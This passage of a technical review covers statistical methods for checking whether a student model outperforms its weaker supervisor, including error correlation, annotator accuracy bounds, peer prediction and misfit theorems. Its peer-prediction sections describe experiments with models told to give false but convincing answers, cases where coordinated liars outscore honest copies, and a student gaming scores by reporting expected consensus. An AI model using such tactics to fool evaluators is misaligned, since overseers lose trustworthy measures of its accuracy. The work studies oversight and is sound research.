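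Error consistency is harder to interpret when the supervisor and student differ in accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 80% of items and the student on 95%, error consistency cannot exceed 0.35, even if the supervisor makes every error the student makes. If the student is always right, error consistency is 0. A low value may therefore mean only that the student is much more accurate.

Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as a match. Kim and colleagues instead measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the table, the rate is 60% (6 out of 10), compared with 33% if each model picked one of the three wrong options at random. On yes-or-no items the rate is always 100%, so this measure isn't useful in the running example.

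Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which distinguishes between wrong answers and also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Two models that give a pair of options 49% and 51%, and 51% and 49%, have different favourites but nearly identical views. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is:

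expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA is then calculated from the observed and expected agreement in the same way as error consistency. If both models in the table put all their probability on one option for each question, the observed agreement is 0.76, the expected agreement is 0.653, and CAPA is 0.31. On yes-or-no items without probabilities, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

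### Models from different companies

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

Having the same developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset where architecture was known. The rate also rose with accuracy. On HELM, the study's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would match on 60% of their shared errors, and that two models one standard deviation above average would match on 74%. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer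 to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

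Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because two unrelated models will both choose an especially tempting wrong option more often than random guessing would suggest. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than their error rates and the tempting options would predict. The average excess was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

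### Newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each matched the reference answer 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For five smaller open-weight models, with an average accuracy of 66%, the correlation between errors was 0.20.

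In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Correlations were only slightly higher within model families than between them (0.53 against 0.46 on the mixture, and 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro), so choosing a supervisor from another company would do little to prevent shared errors.

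A student is usually more capable than its supervisor, so the figure for mixed pairs may be the most relevant. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one. The difference in accuracy caps this correlation at about 0.5, so it does not explain such a low value. If the student and supervisor in the running example had a correlation of 0.07, the student would be about 87% accurate. However, none of the leading models here had trained on the smaller models' labels.

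Errors in the answer key can make strong models' mistakes look more correlated than they are. Suppose two models are each right on 96% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on a random 4% of the items. When both models are right and the key is wrong, both count as wrong. Each model then appears about 92% accurate, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46. The same faulty key would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between one of these models and an independent one that scores 66%.

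These figures closely resemble the results for the leading models and the mixed pairs, although a faulty answer key would not explain the correlation of 0.20 among the smaller models. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by reversing up to 10% of the reference labels at random, and the average correlation among ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges made many errors, so a few bad labels mattered less than they would for a model that is rarely wrong, such as GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics questions described earlier.

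In other cases, a faulty answer key does not seem to be the main cause of shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. Different models' errors had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 across four data sets. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

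Correlations between forecasting errors should not be compared directly with correlations on questions that have a fixed answer, because forecasters are surprised by the same events. If three models each give a 10% chance to something that then happens, they all have the same large error, even if 10% was a sensible forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so shared surprises probably don't explain all of the correlation between the models.

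It is also unclear how much of the increase over time comes from models being newer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.06 between two models from 2024 to 0.18 between two from 2026. The newer models were also more often large and closed, so the study could not separate the effects of age, size and being closed. The models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so at least some of the convergence may have been towards better answers.

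### Similar judges and different students

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

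The pattern also held for unrelated models. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. A supervisor that judges its own student may therefore reward it for sharing the supervisor's errors.

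Students seem to learn more from supervisors that differ from them. Goel and colleagues trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, on 15 yes-or-no language tasks. They measured how similar each pair was before training and how much the student's accuracy improved afterward. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the initial difference in accuracy between the two models.

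The researchers left out three other supervisors because training on their labels made students worse on some tasks, so the results describe cases where this kind of training mostly worked. The researchers also measured improvement against the student's own performance before training. A student can improve a lot and still be worse than its supervisor, so low similarity before training is not evidence that the student outperforms its supervisor afterward.

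### When the student learns from the supervisor

Compared with other pairs of models, a student and its supervisor have an extra reason to share errors, because the student trains on the supervisor's labels. When a label is wrong, training penalizes the correct answer and pushes the student towards the supervisor's error. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, though their own students trained only briefly, on limited data.

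Burns and colleagues measured how often the students agreed with their supervisors, both overall and separately for items where the supervisor was right and where it was wrong. With ordinary training, overall agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This proves that some errors were copied, because a student can agree with the supervisor's correct answers only as often as the supervisor gives them:

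shared errors ≥ agreement rate − supervisor's accuracy

The supervisor in the running example got 800 items right. If the student had agreed with it on 850 items, at least 50 of those answers would have been shared errors. The student agreed on only 740, so the rule does not show that it copied any errors.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also tried training the student to be more confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the supervisor's labels. This reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mostly on items where the supervisor was wrong.

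Copying can also increase as training goes on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose when to stop closed an extra 15 percentage points of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels. Using the supervisor's labels instead gained only about 5 points. Someone without true labels would therefore have trouble noticing when a student had started to learn the wrong things.

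A student can copy many errors and still outperform its supervisor if it gets few other items wrong. Let *d* be the disagreement rate and *a* the supervisor's accuracy. On yes-or-no items, the student wins a disagreement whenever it does not copy an error, and it has to win more than half of them. It is therefore better if:

share of the supervisor's errors it copies < 1 − *d* / (2(1 − *a*))

In the running example, the limit is 35%, or 70 of the supervisor's 200 errors.

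In experiments by Goel and colleagues, the supervisors were right on 79% of items on average, and the students, which were larger models, were right on 82.5% after training. The researchers also trained the same larger models on true labels. When the supervisor was wrong but the model trained on true labels was right, the student copied the supervisor's error about 28% of the time. When the supervisor and the model trained on true labels were both wrong, the student copied the supervisor's error about 88% of the time.

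Together, these averages imply that the students copied roughly 60% of their supervisors' errors. They were still more accurate than their supervisors because they got wrong only about 5% of the items their supervisors got right. They would have agreed with their supervisors on about 88% of items, and at that level of agreement, a student outperforms its supervisor only if it copies less than about 70% of the errors. The student in the running example disagrees with its supervisor much more often, so it has to copy a smaller share of the errors to outperform it. If it copied 60% of them, its accuracy would be only 70%.

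Equally accurate supervisors can harm a student by different amounts, depending on whether the student can learn their errors. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. In one, the student's error is only 3 because the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern that it cannot represent and so does not learn. In the other, the student can represent the pattern and learns it, and its error is 6.

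Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be a bigger problem when the supervisors are people. The student models in their experiments had little earlier practice at predicting what a smaller model would say. A future model trained on a huge amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

### Using measurements from other tasks

Separating shared errors from shared correct answers requires true labels. In the running example, the overlap is the agreement rate of 74%, but the overlap expected by chance depends on the student's accuracy. The evaluator would therefore need to know the student's accuracy to calculate the number meant to estimate it. CAPA has the same problem. Its observed agreement can be calculated without labels, but its expected agreement depends on the probabilities that the models give to the correct options.

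One way around this is to measure the correlation on tasks with trusted labels and assume it is the same on the unlabelled task. Some results suggest this assumption could hold. Hossain and colleagues tested ten open-weight judges, whose average correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.27 on three data sets. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56 on one data set and 0.60 on another, although their average accuracy fell from 92% to 71%.

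Other measurements varied more. The correlation between three Gemini models was 0.42 on the first of those data sets and 0.32 on the second. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, compared with 42% and 60% on Kim and colleagues' leaderboards. In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, similarity depended mostly on the task and differed little between pairs of models on the same task. Finding that a student and supervisor make different mistakes on one task may therefore be weak evidence that they do so on another.

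Chen's correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 differ by only 0.08, but in the running example a change of about that size moves the student's estimated accuracy by five percentage points.

The unlabelled task is also likely to be harder than the labelled ones, since people often lack trusted labels because a task is hard. A supervisor may make mostly careless slips on easy tasks but have consistent misunderstandings, which a student can learn, on hard ones. Suppose the evaluator finds that the student copies 25% of the supervisor's errors on easy tasks. If the evaluator assumes the same rate in the running example, the student's estimated accuracy is 84%. If the student actually copies 45% of the errors on the harder items, its accuracy is 76%, and the evaluator has certified a student that is worse than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions,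 which is reassuring, but all of those questions had known answers.

Question format can also affect how often models fail together. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without giving answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions, a larger share than in the multiple-choice version.

Measurements between models may also be a poor guide to how often human supervisors and AI students make the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on three kinds of altered picture, including line drawings. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, but on two of the three kinds of picture, the consistency between people and networks was close to zero. Such low consistency would help a human supervising an AI student, but the result may not apply to language models, because they learn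 largely from what people write, while these networks learned from labelled photographs.

Tieman and Markou looked for signs of shared errors in the models' writing. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts had in common. Pairs with less in common tended to share fewer errors on the benchmarks, which they had answered separately. The correlation between dissimilarity in writing and shared errors was −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The measure might help someone choose between possible supervisors, but the correlation is much too weak to estimate how many errors a particular pair shares.

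A more direct solution is to get some trusted labels for the new task. Hossain and colleagues found that 25 to 100 labels were enough to update the correlations for a method that selects which of a group's verdicts to keep. Certifying a student would take more precision. Klein and colleagues show that even with 400 labelled items, the 95% interval for error consistency can be about 0.2 wide. With an interval that wide, an estimate of 0.19 would put the student's accuracy in the running example anywhere from about 73% to 86%. An evaluator who can get trusted labels would do better to label items where the student and supervisor disagree, and count how often each is right.

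## Can a group of imperfect labellers certify a model that beats them?

Many data sets come from a group of people who label the same items, rather than from a single supervisor. Their disagreements limit how accurate they can be on average. Xu and colleagues base a certificate on this limit, using only the labellers' answers to calculate an upper bound on the average labeller's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound exceeds the labellers' upper bound and the assumptions hold, the model is more accurate than the average labeller.

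### A ceiling for the annotators

Two annotators who are both right on an item must agree on it, so people who often disagree can't all be very accurate. Let *g* be the mean agreement rate over all pairs of annotators, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Then:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √*g*

Xu and colleagues prove this by assuming that annotators' correct answers are positively correlated, meaning that each annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on the items that another gets right. Two annotators with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ are then both right on at least a share *a*₁*a*₂ of the items, so they agree on at least that share. Averaging over all pairs shows that *g* is at least the square of the average accuracy, so the ceiling on average accuracy is √*g*.

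The ceiling holds even without this assumption. If a share *s* of the annotators is right on an item, two annotators drawn at random (possibly the same person twice) are both right with probability *s*². So *g* is at least the average of *s*² over all items, which is never less than the square of the average of *s*. The average of *s* is the average annotator's accuracy, so that accuracy is at most √*g*.

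Counting each annotator's agreement with themselves makes the ceiling loose for small groups, so Xu and colleagues also use a tighter version that leaves out this self-agreement. The tighter version does need the assumption. For example, two annotators who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, but never wrong on the same one, agree on 60% of items, and the tighter ceiling would wrongly put their accuracy at 77% or less. Even when the assumption holds, this ceiling is exact only if the annotators are equally accurate. Otherwise it can be slightly too low, by an amount that shrinks as the group grows.

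### A floor for the model

Next, the evaluator pools the annotators' answers, for instance by majority vote, and counts how often the model agrees with the result. Xu and colleagues prove that:

model's accuracy ≥ its agreement rate with the pooled answer

The model is right at least as often as it agrees with the pool, provided that, where the pool is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the pool's mistake. When the model and the pool agree, the model is right except where they share a mistake. By assumption, there are at least as many items on which the pool is wrong and the model is right as there are shared mistakes, so the model has at least as many correct answers as agreements with the pool.

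On yes-or-no items, the assumption means that the model copies no more than half of the pool's errors. Xu and colleagues call it rather mild in the published version of their paper, because even random guessing satisfies it. That argument is less reassuring for a student that has learned from the pool's labels.

Suppose nine annotators replace the supervisor in the running example. Each is right on 80% of the items, and their errors are independent. Any two agree on 68% of items, which makes *g* 71.6% and the ceiling 84.6%. Their majority vote is right on 98% of items. A student with 90% accuracy and independent errors agrees with that vote on 88.4% of items, so the floor is nearly four points above the ceiling.

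These are long-run rates, and a finite sample needs safety margins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the average of *N* independent observations between 0 and 1 exceeds its long-run value by *t* or more with probability at most:

exp(−2*Nt*²)

The same limit applies to falling short by *t*. An evaluator who wants to limit false certificates to 5% can allow 2.5% for each of the two rates. *t* is then 4.3 points for 1,000 items and 1.4 points for 10,000. The evaluator adds *t* to *g* before taking the square root and subtracts *t* from the model's agreement rate. With 1,000 items, the ceiling becomes 87.1% and the floor 84.1%, so the student fails. With 10,000 items, the ceiling is 85.4% and the floor 87.1%, so the student passes.

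Xu and colleagues instead report a confidence score. They find the margins that would exactly close the gap between floor and ceiling, then subtract the two corresponding error probabilities from 1. The score may be somewhat too high because they choose the margins after seeing the data, and Hoeffding's inequality requires margins fixed in advance.

### Testing the bounds

Xu and colleagues first tested the bounds on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects, and the most common shape in another 100. On average, the workers were right on 83.6% of the colours and 54.2% of the shapes. The models were object detectors trained on either 128 or 512 other generated images.

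The bounds held throughout. With more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes, the lower bound for the better detector exceeded the upper bound for the annotators. The weaker colour detector was only slightly better than the annotators, and its lower bound never clearly exceeded their upper bound.

Both assumptions also held. A worker's accuracy on shapes was 58.6% where another worker was right, compared with 54.2% overall. Where the pool was wrong about the colour, both detectors were always right. Where it was wrong about the shape, the weaker detector was right 57.9% of the time and the better one 89.5%. Those percentages are consistent with 11 and 17 out of only 19 images. The workers had labelled only the test images, so the detectors could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a student that trains on the annotators'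 labels.

The researchers then applied the method to two language data sets without known answers. In SNLI, five annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In SST, three annotators rated the sentiment of sentences, which the researchers sorted into two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The table shows the best model on each task.

| Task | Test items | Ceiling | Tighter ceiling | Best model's floor | Published confidence |
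|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10,000 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% (SemBERT) | 0.9999 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 0.62 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% (a version of RoBERTa) | none |

These models date from 2020 and are now of historical interest, but the results show how much the certificate depends on details such as the choice of ceiling. The published confidence scores use the tighter ceilings. With the stricter ones, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 0.71 for SNLI and zero for SST-2. A certificate with a 5% limit needs 0.95, so only SNLI passes, and only with the tighter ceiling.

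There is a reasonable case for using the tighter ceiling here, because the annotators came from a large pool of workers. If a randomly chosen worker supplied each label, the five labels for an item are equally accurate on average. The ceiling is then exact as long as correct answers are positively correlated.

Even a sound certificate would cover only the items in the data set. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that serious limitations in popular language benchmarks affect comparisons between people and models. A model may label SNLI's sentence pairs more accurately than the average annotator without understanding language better.

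### When the student has learned the group's mistakes

The method can't certify the student in the original running example. A single labeller always agrees with itself, so the ceiling is 100%. Knowing that the supervisor's accuracy is 80% doesn't help either, because the floor is only 74%. The evaluator could ask the supervisor the same questions several times and treat each round as a separate annotator. This would lower the ceiling if the supervisor made random slips, but not if it repeated the same mistakes.

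With a larger group, the method compares the student with the average annotator, not with the pool. In the nine-annotator example, it certified a student with 90% accuracy, although the majority vote was right on 98% of items. If that student was trained on majority votes, the pool is its supervisor and is more accurate than the student. The method can't certify a student as better than the pool, because the pool is effectively a single labeller with a ceiling of 100%.

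The bigger danger is that the student has learned the errors in the pooled labels. Pooling removes many of the annotators' random errors but keeps the errors that most of them share.

For example, suppose nine annotators are each right on 98% of 800 straightforward items and 30% of 200 misleading ones, with independent errors within each set. Their average accuracy is 84.4%. Their majority vote is right on nearly all the straightforward items but only about 10% of the misleading ones, or 82% overall. A student that perfectly reproduces the majority vote has a floor of 100%, which exceeds the ceiling of 94.7%, so it is certified even though it is 2.4 points less accurate than the average annotator.

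Real students can break the assumption too. Goel and colleagues' students copied roughly 60% of their supervisors' errors, but the floor is valid on yes-or-no items only if students copy at most 50%. The floor would have been more than five points too high, so this method could not have reliably shown that those students were better than their supervisors.

AI labellers share errors too. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten open-weight AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

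Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions with a small set of true labels where possible, and warn that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude. To check the floor, the evaluator needs labels for items that the pool got wrong. A random sample of 100 items from the example above would contain about 18 of these.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction uses a group's answers without treating the pooled answer as ground truth. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as the grades students give one another's essays. Each person's reward depends on how their report relates to other people's.

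Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, predicts what each of them wrote. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to evaluate. For each pair of models, the first model's score is:

score = log P(second model's answer, given the first's) − log P(second model's answer)

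The score uses the expert's probabilities. If the expert gave the second answer a 20% chance at first and a 40% chance after reading the first answer, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the chance instead fell from 20% to 10%, the score would be about −0.69. A model's total score is the sum of these scores over all the other models and all the experts. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses the same quantity, known as pointwise mutual information. The average of this quantity is the mutual information between two sets of answers, a standard measure of how much each reveals about the other.

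In a presentation of their work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking the audience how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and which answer will be the most common in the room. If the circle rolls around the outside, it rotates 4 times, but 3 is a tempting answer. Somebody who knows why the answer is 4 can probably see why others would say 3, but somebody who believes it is 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4.

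### What the incentive theorem guarantees

In the main theorem, each model's answer is private information that the model can report honestly or change. The theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on the probability of each combination of private answers before seeing any of them. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no model can expect a higher score by changing its reports while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

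When everyone is honest, a model's expected score is the mutual information between its private answers and everyone else's. The proof relies on the fact that changing answers cannot increase this information. However, other equilibria can score as high as honesty. If every model swapped yes and no, and the experts knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well.

A shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem allows priors to differ within limits and shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if the groups of models and experts are large and representative. If a question has four options and everybody considers each at least 1% likely, the theorem could require about 7,500 models and as many experts to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments typically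 used a few models and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works with such small groups.

The theorem concerns honesty rather than accuracy, which is the more important limit for certification. It compares the score a model would get by reporting its own answer with the score it would get by reporting something else. A student that honestly reports a mistaken answer is still doing what the scoring rewards, so the theorem does not show that the model with the higher score is right more often.

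If the student and supervisor are the only two models, an ideal expert gives them the same score on every item. By Bayes' rule, if seeing the student's answer doubles the probability of the supervisor's, then seeing the supervisor's answer doubles the probability of the student's. Any difference between their scores must come from other models in the group or from the expert not being ideal.

If there are other models, the student and supervisor still contribute equally to each other's scores, so the comparison depends on how well each predicts the other models' answers. On yes-or-no items with both answers equally common, this generally depends on how often each agrees with those models. The other models therefore play the same role as the independent referee discussed earlier, and the comparison is reliable only if their errors don't favour the student or the supervisor.

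### Results across size gaps

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 domains. Most experiments compared honest models with copies instructed to give false but convincing answers. The experts ranged in size from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction became better at identifying the deceptive copies as the models grew larger relative to the expert, and it worked even when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

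The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't solve a hard question itself, so it relies more on the answer it reads. An honest answer then helps its prediction more, and a false one harms it more. The trend was not perfectly regular. An honest 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored its lying copy on 79% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert.

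Qiu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with the 135-million-parameter expert.

These experiments mostly tested whether a model gives the answer it believes. The evidence on whether the scores identify more accurate models is weaker. Llama models tended to score higher as their size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. Across domains and models, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. It reached 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

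Another experiment tested whether an individual answer's score predicted its correctness, using answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation of peer prediction score with correctness | Correlation of AI judge's score with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
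| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low. But this doesn't explain the negative correlations with the two largest experts, where answers with higher scores were slightly less likely to be correct. The evaluator would need some trusted labels to find out whether a particular expert has this problem, and Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing experts using tasks with known answers.

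### When the others share a mistake

Shared errors can make the more accurate model score lower. In the earlier faulty textbook example, the student is 12 points more accurate than the supervisor, but the supervisor shares the book's mistakes with a hundred other labellers. The supervisor agrees with each of these labellers on 74.5% of items, and the student on 72.4%. If yes and no are equally common, an ideal expert gives the supervisor an average score of 0.125 per labeller and the student 0.104.

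If the student also knew what the textbook said, it could raise its average score to 0.27 by giving the book's answers instead of its own. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes each model has only one private answer per question. But a capable student may well know both the truth and what others are likely to say. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) finds that language models predict a group's opinion substantially better than they predict which answers are correct.

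Something similar happened when Qiu and colleagues varied the number of liars among four copies of a Llama model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three liars scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four lied, and results were mixed when three did. The method also gave good results with models from different families, so it does more than reward similar answers. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

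Peer prediction has had the same difficulty with people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an early experiment in which online workers soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers whose pay didn't depend on honesty gave more truthful reports.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why this is hard to prevent. Students who grade essays might all base their marks on length, which takes no effort to judge, and they would agree closely. If a payment rule uses only the marks, with no prior information about how they should be distributed, it can't distinguish marks based on quality from marks based on length. The paper proves that for any such rule, there are situations in which everybody would earn more by coordinating on the easy signal than by reporting honestly.

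Their alternative compares a random selection of the marks with a trusted grader's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. For every rule they examined that works without knowing the distribution in advance, this needed no more trusted marks than combining the rule with spot checks, and it usually gave a stronger guarantee. Each student's best strategy under it was to grade honestly, whatever the other students did.

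## Does disagreement that remains after training prove improvement?

Training pushes a student to match its supervisor's labels. If the two still differ when training ends, the student could not learn some part of the labels. That part may be mostly the supervisor's mistakes, in which case the remaining disagreement would be evidence of improvement.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this. They define the misfit as the student's error when graded against the supervisor's labels instead of the true ones. Under certain conditions:

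student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All three quantities are mean squared errors, so the theorem concerns numerical answers, such as estimates of how well a molecule dissolves. The evaluator can calculate the misfit without true labels. The supervisor's error stays unknown, but under the theorem's conditions the student's error is lower by at least the misfit. Without true labels, two labellers' answers alone cannot show which labeller is better, so that information must come from the conditions.

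### The geometry of the theorem

We can treat each possible list of answers as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the lists. The correct answers are one point and the supervisor's labels are another. The student can reach only some points, because training adjusts only its final layer.

The theorem has three conditions. The set of points the student can reach must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. The truth must lie in this set. Training must find the point in the set closest to the supervisor's labels.

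The truth, the supervisor and the student form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would also move closer to the supervisor. That step would stay inside the set, because the set is convex and contains both the student and the truth. But the student is already the point in the set closest to the supervisor, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the student's error (the squared distance from student to truth) plus the misfit (the squared distance from student to supervisor).

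If the set is a line or plane that extends without limit, as with a linear final layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

### One misfit, several truths

The second condition is the difficult one. Suppose there are only two items, and the error is the total squared difference over both. The supervisor answers 1 to both, which is the point (1, 1). The student can give any answer to the first item but always answers 0 to the second, so its set of possible answers is the horizontal axis. The point in that set closest to the supervisor is (1, 0), and the misfit is 1.

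| True answers | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Only the first row satisfies the theorem's conditions, and in that row the gain equals the misfit. The evaluator sees the same labels, student and misfit in every row.

The gain here is 1 minus twice the true answer to the second item. The first item doesn't matter, because the student and supervisor agree on it. Li and Cai give the general formula for students with a flat set:

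gain = misfit − 2 × average of (true answer × (supervisor's answer − student's answer))

If the truth is in the student's set, the last term is zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative. In Li and Cai's pair of indistinguishable cases (the last two rows of the table), the misfit is 1 in both, but the gain is −1 in one and 3 in the other.

Making the student more flexible doesn't solve this problem, because a larger set of functions is more likely to contain the supervisor's labels as well as the truth. A student that can match the labels exactly will do so, which makes the misfit zero, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee any improvement. For the guarantee to be useful, the set has to include the truth and exclude the supervisor's labels. A misfit above zero shows that the set excludes the labels, but not that it includes the truth.

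### How closely misfit matched gain

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial tasks in which a random neural network generated the true answers. On 100 tasks, two-layer networks supervised eight-layer networks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even when the truth was slightly outside the student's set. It also tracked the misfit in three tests with non-convex sets.

They then swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, and the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut both models' earlier training from 10 tasks of 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks of 250, which left the eight-layer network with a poorer representation than the two-layer one. An evaluator who assumed the larger model was better would have mistaken the misfit for a gain.

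On real data, the gain still tended to rise with the misfit, but the inequality did not hold. Charikar and colleagues had eight small models supervise a larger one on each of three sets of molecular measurements. In all 24 averages they report, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In five of them, this difference was negative, and no student can have a negative error.

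Their second theorem allows for such shortfalls by adding error terms. One grows in proportion to the truth's distance from the student's set, which the evaluator can't measure without true labels. Others shrink slowly as the number of weak labels used in training grows, and halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among several supervisors by training a student on each one's labels and keeping the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. The supervisors' true errors no longer cancel out in this comparison, so the rule requires true labels. It picked the best student on two of the three molecular data sets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. Always using the largest supervisor would have picked the same students on the first two and one with an error of 4.78 on the third.

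### From numbers to classes

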